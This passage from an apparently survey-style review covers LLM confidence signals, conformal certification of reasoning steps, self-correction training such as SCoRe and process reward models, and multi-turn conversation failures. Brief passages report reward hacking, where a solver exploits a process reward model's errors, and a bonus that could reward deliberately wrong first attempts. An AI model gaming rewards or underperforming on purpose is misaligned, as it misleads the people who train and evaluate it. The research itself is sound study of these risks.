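| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

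Using eight samples instead of one improved stated confidence by 0.101 in mathematics but by less than 0.05 elsewhere. The combined score did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight.

Agreement between samples and stated confidence carry different information when there are few samples. With two samples, agreement sorts questions into only two groups, and stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. If both samples state 90% confidence, the combined score is 0.95 when their answers match and 0.70 when they differ. As the number of samples grows, the two signals rank questions more similarly, so combining them adds less. The exact weights hardly matter, as long as both signals get some weight.

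The mathematics results depend heavily on the AIME competition, which contributes only 60 problems but makes up a third of the average. Without it, stated confidence improves by 7.5 points from one sample to eight. The combined score with two samples is 0.816, about the same as the 0.812 for stated confidence with eight, so it still greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

Del and colleagues tried telling the models to verify their reasoning before stating their confidence, and having them reread the full reasoning in a separate pass. Neither was clearly better than just asking for a confidence. Law remained difficult whatever the method, with an AUROC of 0.57 for a single stated confidence and 0.68 for the combined score with eight samples. AUROC measures only how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so a combined score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of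 being right.

### Confidence in single steps

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether the confidence models state as they write can show which step went wrong. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and gave two confidence scores after every step, one for that step and one for all the work so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first wrong step. On 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it correctly identified the first wrong step in 85.

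Confidence in a whole derivation should fall as the steps accumulate. A model that is 95% sure of each of six steps, given that the earlier ones are right, should be only about 74% sure of all six. But at the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in the derivation was between 95% and 99.9%, within half a percentage point of their confidence in the latest step alone. Confidence in the derivation dropped by ten percentage points or more at fewer than 9% of first errors in Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2% in the other models.

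Using confidence to detect whether a derivation had already gone wrong gave an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60. Using the step number alone gave 0.69 to 0.74, because a derivation has had more chances to go wrong by step eight than by step two. When Theron compared only steps with the same number, the AUROC for confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56.

This is strong evidence against using a small model's running confidence to decide when it should backtrack. It may not apply to thinking models or much larger ones, which the study did not test. The models also had to judge each step while writing the solution, and they might do better if they read it with a fresh start.

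Uncertainty estimates based on sampling can also drop after a mistake. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy, which is how much sampled answers differ in meaning, on false claims in long factual answers by small Qwen3 models. Entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. The later false claims were also nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. A reader who finds one false claim therefore has reason to check the claims after it, even if the model's sampled answers agree on them.

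### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

The models in Theron's study were better at responding to doubt than at expressing it. Theron cut off faulty derivations just after the first wrong step, replaced both stated confidences with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same to derivations that were still correct.

| Model | Faulty derivations that reached the right answer (95% tag → 10% tag) | Correct derivations that reached the right answer (95% tag → 10% tag) | Share of flags that must be right |
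|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 45% |

The low-confidence tag made every model correct its mistakes more often, although it didn't indicate what was wrong. Also telling models to re-examine their work whenever confidence fell below 50% raised the success rate further, to 38.5% for Phi-4. But the tag also led models to abandon sound reasoning.

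The last column shows what share of a monitor's tags must fall on wrong steps for tagging to help overall. For Llama, a tag on a wrong step raises the chance of success by 10.2 points and a tag on a right step lowers it by 13.0, so the share must be more than 13.0/(13.0 + 10.2), or 56%.

That standard is hard to meet when errors are rare. In the earlier example with one wrong step in 100 and an AUROC of 0.83, if a monitor caught half the wrong steps, only about 5% of its flags would be correct. False alarms also accumulate over a derivation. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first five sound steps.

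### Choosing the next step by certainty

Instead of waiting for a mistake, a program can generate several versions of the next step and keep the one the model is most certain about. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* tests this using *self-certainty*, which comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens:

C = −(1/(n × V)) × Σ ln(V × p)

Here n is the number of tokens in the step, V is the number in the model's vocabulary, and the sum covers every vocabulary token at every position. C is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as their probabilities become more uneven. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.51.

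The program samples two, four or eight candidate steps, adds the one with the highest C to the solution and repeats. On mathematics problems, this method did better than a single attempt for Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. It often matched or beat a majority vote over complete solutions with a similar amount of computation.

Most of the benefit came from selection in the first few steps. In a test of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with 16 candidates per step, selecting only at the start gave the best accuracy, and selecting at every step made it worse. One explanation is that early steps set the plan, while repeated selection in later steps favours those that look certain over those that are right. The test used only 100 problems, so it is weak evidence about exactly when to stop selecting.

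Correct solutions also had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the beginning. Easy problems would produce both more certainty and more correct answers, so this difference doesn't show that certainty identifies good steps. The accuracy gains are better evidence that it does, but they come from small models without extended thinking.

### A guarantee for the opening steps

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide one by using past cases with known answers to set a cut-off. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reasoning in a method called CROP, which keeps the opening part of a solution and sends the rest for review or repair.

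CROP needs a score for the risk that each step is wrong, and a set of n solutions in which someone has marked the errors. For any cut-off, it keeps each solution's steps up to the first one whose risk is above the cut-off. It then chooses the highest cut-off for which

(1 + number of solutions with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the error rate the user will accept. With 199 marked solutions and an α of 5%, at most nine of them may have an error in the part that CROP keeps. The chance that the kept part of a new solution contains a marked error is then at most 5%.

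In one example, James has 90 Pokémon cards, loses 8 and buys 14. The model left out the lost cards and gave a total of 104 instead of 96. That step's risk score was 0.473, above the cut-off of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two correct steps before it. A model that continued from those two steps reached the right answer. Several later steps in the original solution had very low risk scores because their arithmetic was correct, even though it started from the wrong total. CROP therefore discards the first step above the cut-off and everything after it.

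The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, but then CROP may keep very little. It also holds however strongly the steps in a solution depend on one another. But it assumes that new solutions come from the same mix as the marked ones, with the same kinds of problem, model, prompts and marking rules. A developer who switches to a new model or a harder task needs to mark new solutions and calibrate again.

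The 5% risk is also an average over solutions. If all the failures fell on the hardest fifth of problems, the risk on those would be 25%. Cheung and colleagues found higher risk on harder problems and on the longest solutions, where people most need a guarantee. The risk also compounds when a task combines many solutions. With 20 independent solutions, all the kept parts would be free of errors only 36% of the time.

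With a 5% limit, CROP kept 82% of steps on GSM8K, compared with 78% for a method that accepts or rejects whole solutions. Other models then finished the problems from the kept steps. In five of eight tests, they did better than with any alternative input, by up to 5.5 percentage points, and in the other three they did slightly worse. The guarantee covers the steps CROP keeps but doesn't ensure that the final answer is right.

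CROP works only on finished solutions. In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead stop the model as soon as its estimated risk crosses a calibrated cut-off. Their guarantee relies on the same assumption about new cases. They also show that meeting a guarantee can make a method less useful. On one set of questions, an earlier conformal method kept only 17% of claims on average, and often none.

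### Deferring, resampling and asking

A company can use stated confidence and agreement to decide which answers a person should review, but it should set the cut-off using its own model and tasks. Althoubi trained a six-signal predictor of correctness on Google's Gemma models and applied it to the Olmo family. The predictor still ranked Olmo's answers well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a predictor trained on Olmo itself. A cut-off that sent the right number of Gemma's answers for review could therefore send far too many or too few of Olmo's.

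Good ranking may also fail to improve decisions. Althoubi cites a system that used confidence to choose among three models for each question and scored 0.36, compared with 0.40 for always using the middle model.

Resampling and taking the most common answer can remove errors that vary between samples. Giving more weight to confident answers seems to add little. Althoubi tried this in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and it did not reliably beat a plain majority vote in any of them. The two kinds of vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Weighting can only choose among the answers sampled, so if all ten samples put the shirt's original price at $96, it cannot produce $100.

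Correcting a mistake like that requires information from outside the model, such as a document, a person or a different model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Adding a second model's internal signals to a trained error detector raised its AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. That detector needs labelled examples and access to both models' internals, but anyone can ask a second model the same question and check the answer more carefully if the two disagree.

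## Training a model to check and correct its own solution

Developers would like a model to find its own mistakes, because a second model or a human reviewer isn't always available. In the simplest case, a model reviews its own solution without being told whether the solution is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of that time usually did worse after such a review.

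### Asking a model to look again

The researchers asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again with the review in view. They did this for up to two rounds on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions:

| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | With reviews that stop once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
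| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column explains why earlier studies had reported success. In those studies, the loop ended as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key, so a review could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Under this rule, a model that picked a new option at random in each round would rise from 75.8% to 87.9% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore hardly evidence that it could find its mistakes.

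The drops in GPT-4's accuracy are less certain than those in GPT-3.5's, because Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each set. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt's wording. After one round of review, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. None of the prompts they tried on Llama 2 or GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

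All of these models are now old, and the experiment tested only prompting. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that self-correction can work after large-scale fine-tuning.

### Rewarding steps instead of answers

One way to teach a model to judge reasoning is process supervision, which gives feedback on every step rather than only on the final answer, as outcome supervision does. In both cases, developers usually train a separate reward model. A process reward model estimates the chance that each step is right.

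The best-known study is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people to read solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Training used the labels only up to the first wrong step. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They chose mainly wrong solutions that their current reward model rated highly, because these showed where the model's ratings were wrong.

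"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes a reward model trained on labels for individual steps. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. A solution with steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 would score 0.38. A model built from GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This method solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two large reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that held the data constant.

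This is strong evidence that step labels produce a better checker. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use the labels to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result doesn't show whether step labels also produce a better solver.

Developers mostly trained later thinking models on final-answer rewards instead, partly because few can pay for 800,000 labels in every new field. Researchers have tried to estimate a step's quality automatically, for example from how often solutions that continue from it end correctly. But *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a process reward model learns from imperfect labels, and that a solver trained against it can exploit its mistakes, earning more reward without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly argues that these models are opaque and can be gamed, problems that checking the final answer had removed.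 *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites evidence that existing process reward models generalise poorly to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

Final-answer rewards may also teach some of the same skill. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a solution is right and rewards it only for a correct verdict. A model that checks the steps accurately is more likely to reach the right verdict, so the training strengthens step checking too.

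Even so, one small comparison favours step-level feedback. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* prepared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for self-correction training in two ways. After that training, the version first taught to prefer correct next steps over wrong ones scored 55.6% on MATH and 87.9% on GSM8K, against 53.3% and 83.6% for the version that began with ordinary reinforcement learning. The step-level version learned from fixed pairs of steps, so it had no reward model to exploit. The comparison is therefore a fair test of finer feedback, but not of the reward-model approach that developers of thinking models avoided.

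### Rewarding improvement between attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoRe, a method for training a model to improve on its own first attempt. In one example, the model must find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It calculates the product as 192 but wrongly gives the remainder as 1. When told there might be an error, it replaces the 8 with 1, its remainder on division by 7, gets a product of 24 and correctly answers 3.

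The obvious way to teach this is to collect written corrections and train the model to imitate them. The researchers tried several versions with Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 MATH problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
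| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs in which both are right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. First, the written corrections fix the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the old attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Second, models learned to keep their first answer, which is why the fourth row shows no changes.

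Ordinary reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model practises on its own current attempts. But it also taught the model to stop changing its answers. On the training problems, giving the best possible answer first and then repeating it earns as much reward as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the opening stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can then earn more only by making the second attempt better. In the next stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus:

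bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the model earns an extra 2 for correcting a wrong answer, loses 2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and gets no adjustment for repeating an answer.

This bonus could encourage the model to get its first attempt wrong. With an α of 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 3 in total, while two right attempts earn 2. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

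Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. The model's second attempt went from 11.2 points less accurate than its first to 4.4 points more accurate. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. The best model trained in the usual way to answer once reached 61.8%, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt.

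The results on programming were better. Before training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 53.7% to 56.7% between attempts. After training, it rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. The trained model corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9% before training.

Even after SCoRe training, the model changed right answers to wrong ones too often on MATH for its checks to help in a long chain of easy steps. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers but changed 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If a model with 99% step accuracy checked every step at those rates, its error rate per step would rise from 1% to 3.2%. A model would probably make fewer of these mistakes on easy steps than on hard problems, but at the same correction rate, checking would help only if it made less than 0.15% of correct steps wrong.

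### Steps that flag and fix an error

With SCoRe, the model reviews a finished solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* instead has the model correct itself while it is still writing. Each step is an ordinary solution step, a flag that the previous step is wrong, or a corrected version of the flagged step.

Training starts by teaching the model to prefer right next steps to wrong ones. The researchers then give it a solution whose latest step is wrong and train it to prefer a continuation that flags and fixes the error over one that continues without correcting it. A variant adds an explanation of the error, written by GPT-4o.

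The researchers trained seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are the average gains over the untrained models, in percentage points. GaoKao 2023 comes from Chinese university entrance exams and OCW from undergraduate science courses:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring right steps only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| With flags and fixes | 1.1 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
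| With explanations as well | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Most of the gain on MATH came from learning to prefer right steps, and learning to correct added only 0.2 points. Correction training added more on OCW, an average of 2.5 points, but OCW has only 272 problems, so that is about seven more solved per model. Gains were smaller on newer models, possibly because they already corrected themselves more often.

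The paper also compares its method with two earlier ones on Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier methods flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps, while the new one flagged 33%. But the new method slightly raised the model's accuracy on MATH compared with no extra training, and both earlier methods slightly lowered it. False alarms could explain this result, although the paper does not report how often each method flagged a correct step.

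One of the paper's examples shows that noticing an error and repairing it are separate skills. A cleaner has five 8-hour days to clean 80 classrooms at 15 minutes each, and the problem is to find what percentage of the day this takes. The untrained model divides 20 hours by a single 8-hour day and gets 250%. It flags this as impossible but keeps repeating the same calculation. The trained model also gets 250% and makes two wrong guesses about the cause. It then accounts for all five days, divides by 40 hours and gets 50%.

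### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured these skills separately and proposed the Error Depth Hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors they do make are "deeper" and harder to self-correct. An arithmetic slip is shallow because the model can find it by redoing the sum. If the model has misunderstood the question, which is a deep error, every later calculation may still be right, so redoing them may not reveal the mistake.

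Li gave three models the same 500 harder problems from GSM8K and asked each model to review the ones it had got wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Fixed after one review | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The paper emphasises the results after one review, but these are weak evidence because DeepSeek fixed 5 of its 30 errors and would have drawn level with GPT-3.5 by fixing three more. The gap after three rounds is much too large to be due to chance.

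Even that gap may be due more to the problems than to the models. DeepSeek is the strongest of the three, so the 30 problems it got wrong may be harder for any model to correct. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of DeepSeek's apparent errors than of the other models'. A fairer test would give every model the same wrong solutions to correct.

The evidence about depth is even weaker. Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's were in calculation, but each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's reported split of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from 30 errors, though it would fit nine errors split four, three and two.

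The experiment also leaves out correct solutions. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but it might have labelled many correct ones as wrong too. In Huang's tests, GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to keep its original answer, which preserves both right and wrong answers.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in their survey, *The Horizon Gap*, that if the hypothesis is right, self-correction could get worse as models improve. This is plausible and fits the finding that larger models' remaining errors more often recur in every sample. But results from three old models cannot establish a trend. Even if better models can fix a smaller share of their errors, they can still have fewer errors left. After one review, DeepSeek still had 25 wrong answers and GPT-3.5 had 123.

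### What "wait, let me check" does

Thinking models check their work without being asked, often in passages that begin with "Wait". Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this changes the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight thinking models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. In each response, they marked every place where the model reached a possible answer.

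More than 90% of the checks made after an answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. These checks used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

A model that is usually right has little to correct, so its checks can be useful even if they rarely change the answer. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but the share of problems it got wrong rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. That is a quarter more errors, and many users would use the extra tokens to avoid them. *DoubtLess* (2026) cuts the thinking after an answer by half, and in one example, a remaining check restored an equation's solution that the model had wrongly ruled out.

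Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the models' first answers rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit from later checking rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped mainly by improving the first answers. But if a model corrected a mistake before reaching any answer, the study credited that correction to the first answer, so it could miss much of the useful self-correction.

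In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 85% to 95% of a model's checks on its intermediate results only confirmed what it had already written. The rest found something to correct. Many of the confirming checks were avoidable, since the researchers saved up to 20% of tokens without losing accuracy by skipping the kinds of checks that had rarely found errors before.

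A change of approach partway through a solution can also be a sign of trouble. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines explicit changes of strategy, mostly in small models during reinforcement learning. Responses with such a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. Most of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved anyway, which exaggerates the gap. Among attempts at the same mathematics problem, those with a change of strategy were 8 percentage points less likely to succeed. The model may have changed strategy because it was already stuck, so this doesn't show that the change lowered its chance of success.

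The researchers then asked each question again with a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." On mathematics problems, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Reconsidering corrected about 23% of wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of right ones, so accuracy rose because the model had started with more wrong answers than right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right more than about half the time would lose accuracy. Most of Huang's models were right that often, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Huang's.

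Planting an error in a solution tests more directly whether a model can correct one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step of a correct solution, removed everything after it and let the model continue. Models fixed the error without being prompted to in 27% of these continuations. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) reports that models that express doubt, check and revise more tend to handle corrupted reasoning better. It describes this ability as a by-product of rewarding final answers, and proposes teaching it deliberately by training on corrupted solutions.

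Planted errors may be easier for a model to fix than its own. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, inserts false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6, which a model can catch by adding again. Repeating the arithmetic would not have helped the model in the cleaner example, because its division was correct but it used the wrong number of hours.

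## Finding and repairing errors in conversations and agent tasks

In the experiments on self-correction, each model had the whole problem from the start. In a conversation, the user often gives the facts one message at a time, and a model that answers too early has to revise its answer when it gets the rest. An agent may also have to undo changes it has made to files or bookings. But conversations and agent tasks supply outside information, such as a user's reply or an error message, that a model reviewing its own solution lacks.

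### The same request, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same requests either in one message or spread over several. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. A model given all of this at once can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the multi-message version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one message at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to revise that answer.

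They tested 15 models on 600 requests covering six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, with ten runs of each. On average, models scored 39% lower when the request came in pieces. The rewording was not to blame, because models kept 95% of their original performance when the same pieces arrived together as a list. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Maths, whole request | Maths, in pieces | Performance kept over all six tasks |
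|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 37.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.7% | 70.7% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.2% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| o3 (thinking) | 81.6% | 63.1% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 95.5% | 67.3% | 60.8% |

When given tasks in pieces, the stronger models still scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B, but they lost about the same share of their performance. Thinking did not help either. The two thinking models' replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier.

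Laban and colleagues compared the best and worst runs of each request to separate lost ability from unreliability. They measured ability, which they call aptitude, as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a request, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When requests came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of 50 points between good and bad runs.

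This split partly follows from the definitions. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail, so a good run scores 100 and a bad run scores 0 whenever the success rate is between roughly 10% and 90%. If a model's success rate on a request fell from 95% to 60%, the whole drop would count as unreliability rather than lost aptitude. The result therefore shows that models could usually still succeed in some of their ten runs, much as a high pass@k would.

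Removing the randomness from the model's choice of tokens did not solve the problem. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the request was given whole, but unreliability stayed at around 30 points when the request came in pieces, even with the simulated user's randomness also removed. Even at this setting, a model can give different replies to the same input, and a small difference in an early reply can affect every later one.

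### Why an early answer does lasting harm

Another of their tests suggests that a model's own replies cause much of the drop in scores. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the pieces as a list and 59.1% when it received them one at a time. When the user ended the piecemeal conversation by repeating every fact in one last message, GPT-4o scored 76.6%. The model then had everything it needed, so the remaining loss of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation. When a conversation has gone wrong, a user may therefore do better to start a new one with the full request than to keep correcting the old one.

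Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each wrong final answer. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier replies. Some of those replies were wrong, while others were reasonable at the time but misleading once more facts arrived. In the remaining cases, the model being tested made a new mistake in its last reply.

The researchers used only problems the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the facts at once. This leaves out most problems the model would have failed anyway, so the share of new mistakes is probably higher in ordinary use. The classification also relies on one model's judgment.

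They also found that a model's final reply usually resembled the one before it, about as strongly when the earlier reply was bad as when it was good. In one example, a user in a hurry changes the budget for a trip. The model sticks to its earlier plan of hailing a ride and suggests spending time looking for a carpool. This is similar to self-conditioning, except that the user's new message gives the model what it needs to correct itself.

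### Training models to wait or to revise

A model could avoid many of these errors by waiting until it has the facts, but rewarding only correct answers encourages it to guess instead. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward for abstaining. Some of the training conversations stop before the user has given every fact, and in those the model earns 1 for writing "Abstain" and 0 for anything else. In complete conversations, it earns 1 for a correct answer.

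Training begins with whole requests, which set a baseline for the average reward. The requests are then split into two pieces, and the number of pieces increases each time the model's average reward reaches a set fraction of that baseline. Li and colleagues report that their score for multi-turn performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and that correct abstention rose from 33.5% to 73.4%.

Waiting doesn't help when the user gives a wrong fact and corrects it later, because the model had every reason to answer the first time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues train models to revise instead. Their method, RLSTA, uses conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the facts in a single message. It rewards a right final answer, and adds a smaller "anchor" reward based on how the original model would have responded to the complete request:

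anchor reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the original model would assign to the tokens of the new reply, given the complete request without the earlier conversation. For a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. A reply that follows an outdated plan should score low, because the original model would be unlikely to write it without that plan in its input.

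They trained only on school-level maths, then tested the models on maths and programming requests in pieces, and on maths problems with corrected facts. These are average accuracies over the three tests:

| Model | Before training | Correctness-only reward | With the anchor reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.9% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 47.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% |
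| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.6% |

The anchor reward helped every model, but training on conversations with the usual reward had already produced 60% to 88% of the improvement. The anchor reward may matter more where no program can grade the answer. In another test, training on the anchor reward alone worked about as well as training on both.

RLSTA and the abstention method performed about equally well overall. When a request was split across several messages, Qwen2.5-7B originally kept 55% of its single-message performance, compared with 74% after RLSTA and 76% after the abstention training. RLSTA was better at maths and at calling software tools. The abstention method, whose training had included code, was better at programming and database queries.

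### A model as its own teacher

A model that can solve a problem when it gets all the facts at once can also supply the training signal for solving it when the facts arrive over several messages. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use this idea to train a model in two stages. They first train it to imitate examples in which it holds back or asks for a missing fact, and answers only at the end. Then they run the model on two versions of the same problem. The "teacher" is the original model, which gets the complete request in one message. The "student" is the model in training, which gets the request in pieces, along with its own earlier replies. For each token of an answer written by the teacher, training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

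These are the results on maths problems:

| Model | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | One message, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9% | 78.7% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.2% | 82.4% | 89.4% |

Training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, which is strong evidence that the models could already solve these problems but were held back by the conversation format. When the researchers used the larger Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the smaller model's accuracy on problems given in pieces fell from 39.2% to 30.7%. They point out that larger models have the same weakness in conversations.

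Learning to wait accounted for only part of the gain. For Llama 3.1 8B, imitation alone raised accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding the teacher raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the student wrote them itself. In the SCoRe experiments, models also needed to practise on their own current mistakes. Instructing models to wait, without training them, improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it.

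The method made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at requests in a single message, lowering its score from 60.2% to 52.6%, though the larger models lost at most 4.4 points. The test used only about 100 problems, and the simulated user was cooperative. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy stayed about the same in a small extra test where the user gave false values and later corrected them.

### Working out which reply went wrong

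Even a well-trained assistant will sometimes misunderstand a user, and it may find out only when the user rejects its suggestion. The rejection shows that something is wrong but not what. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) addresses this problem without retraining the model, using a method called Loci that keeps a list of the constraints the assistant has inferred. In the paper's example, a user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m., so every flight it then suggests will be wrong.

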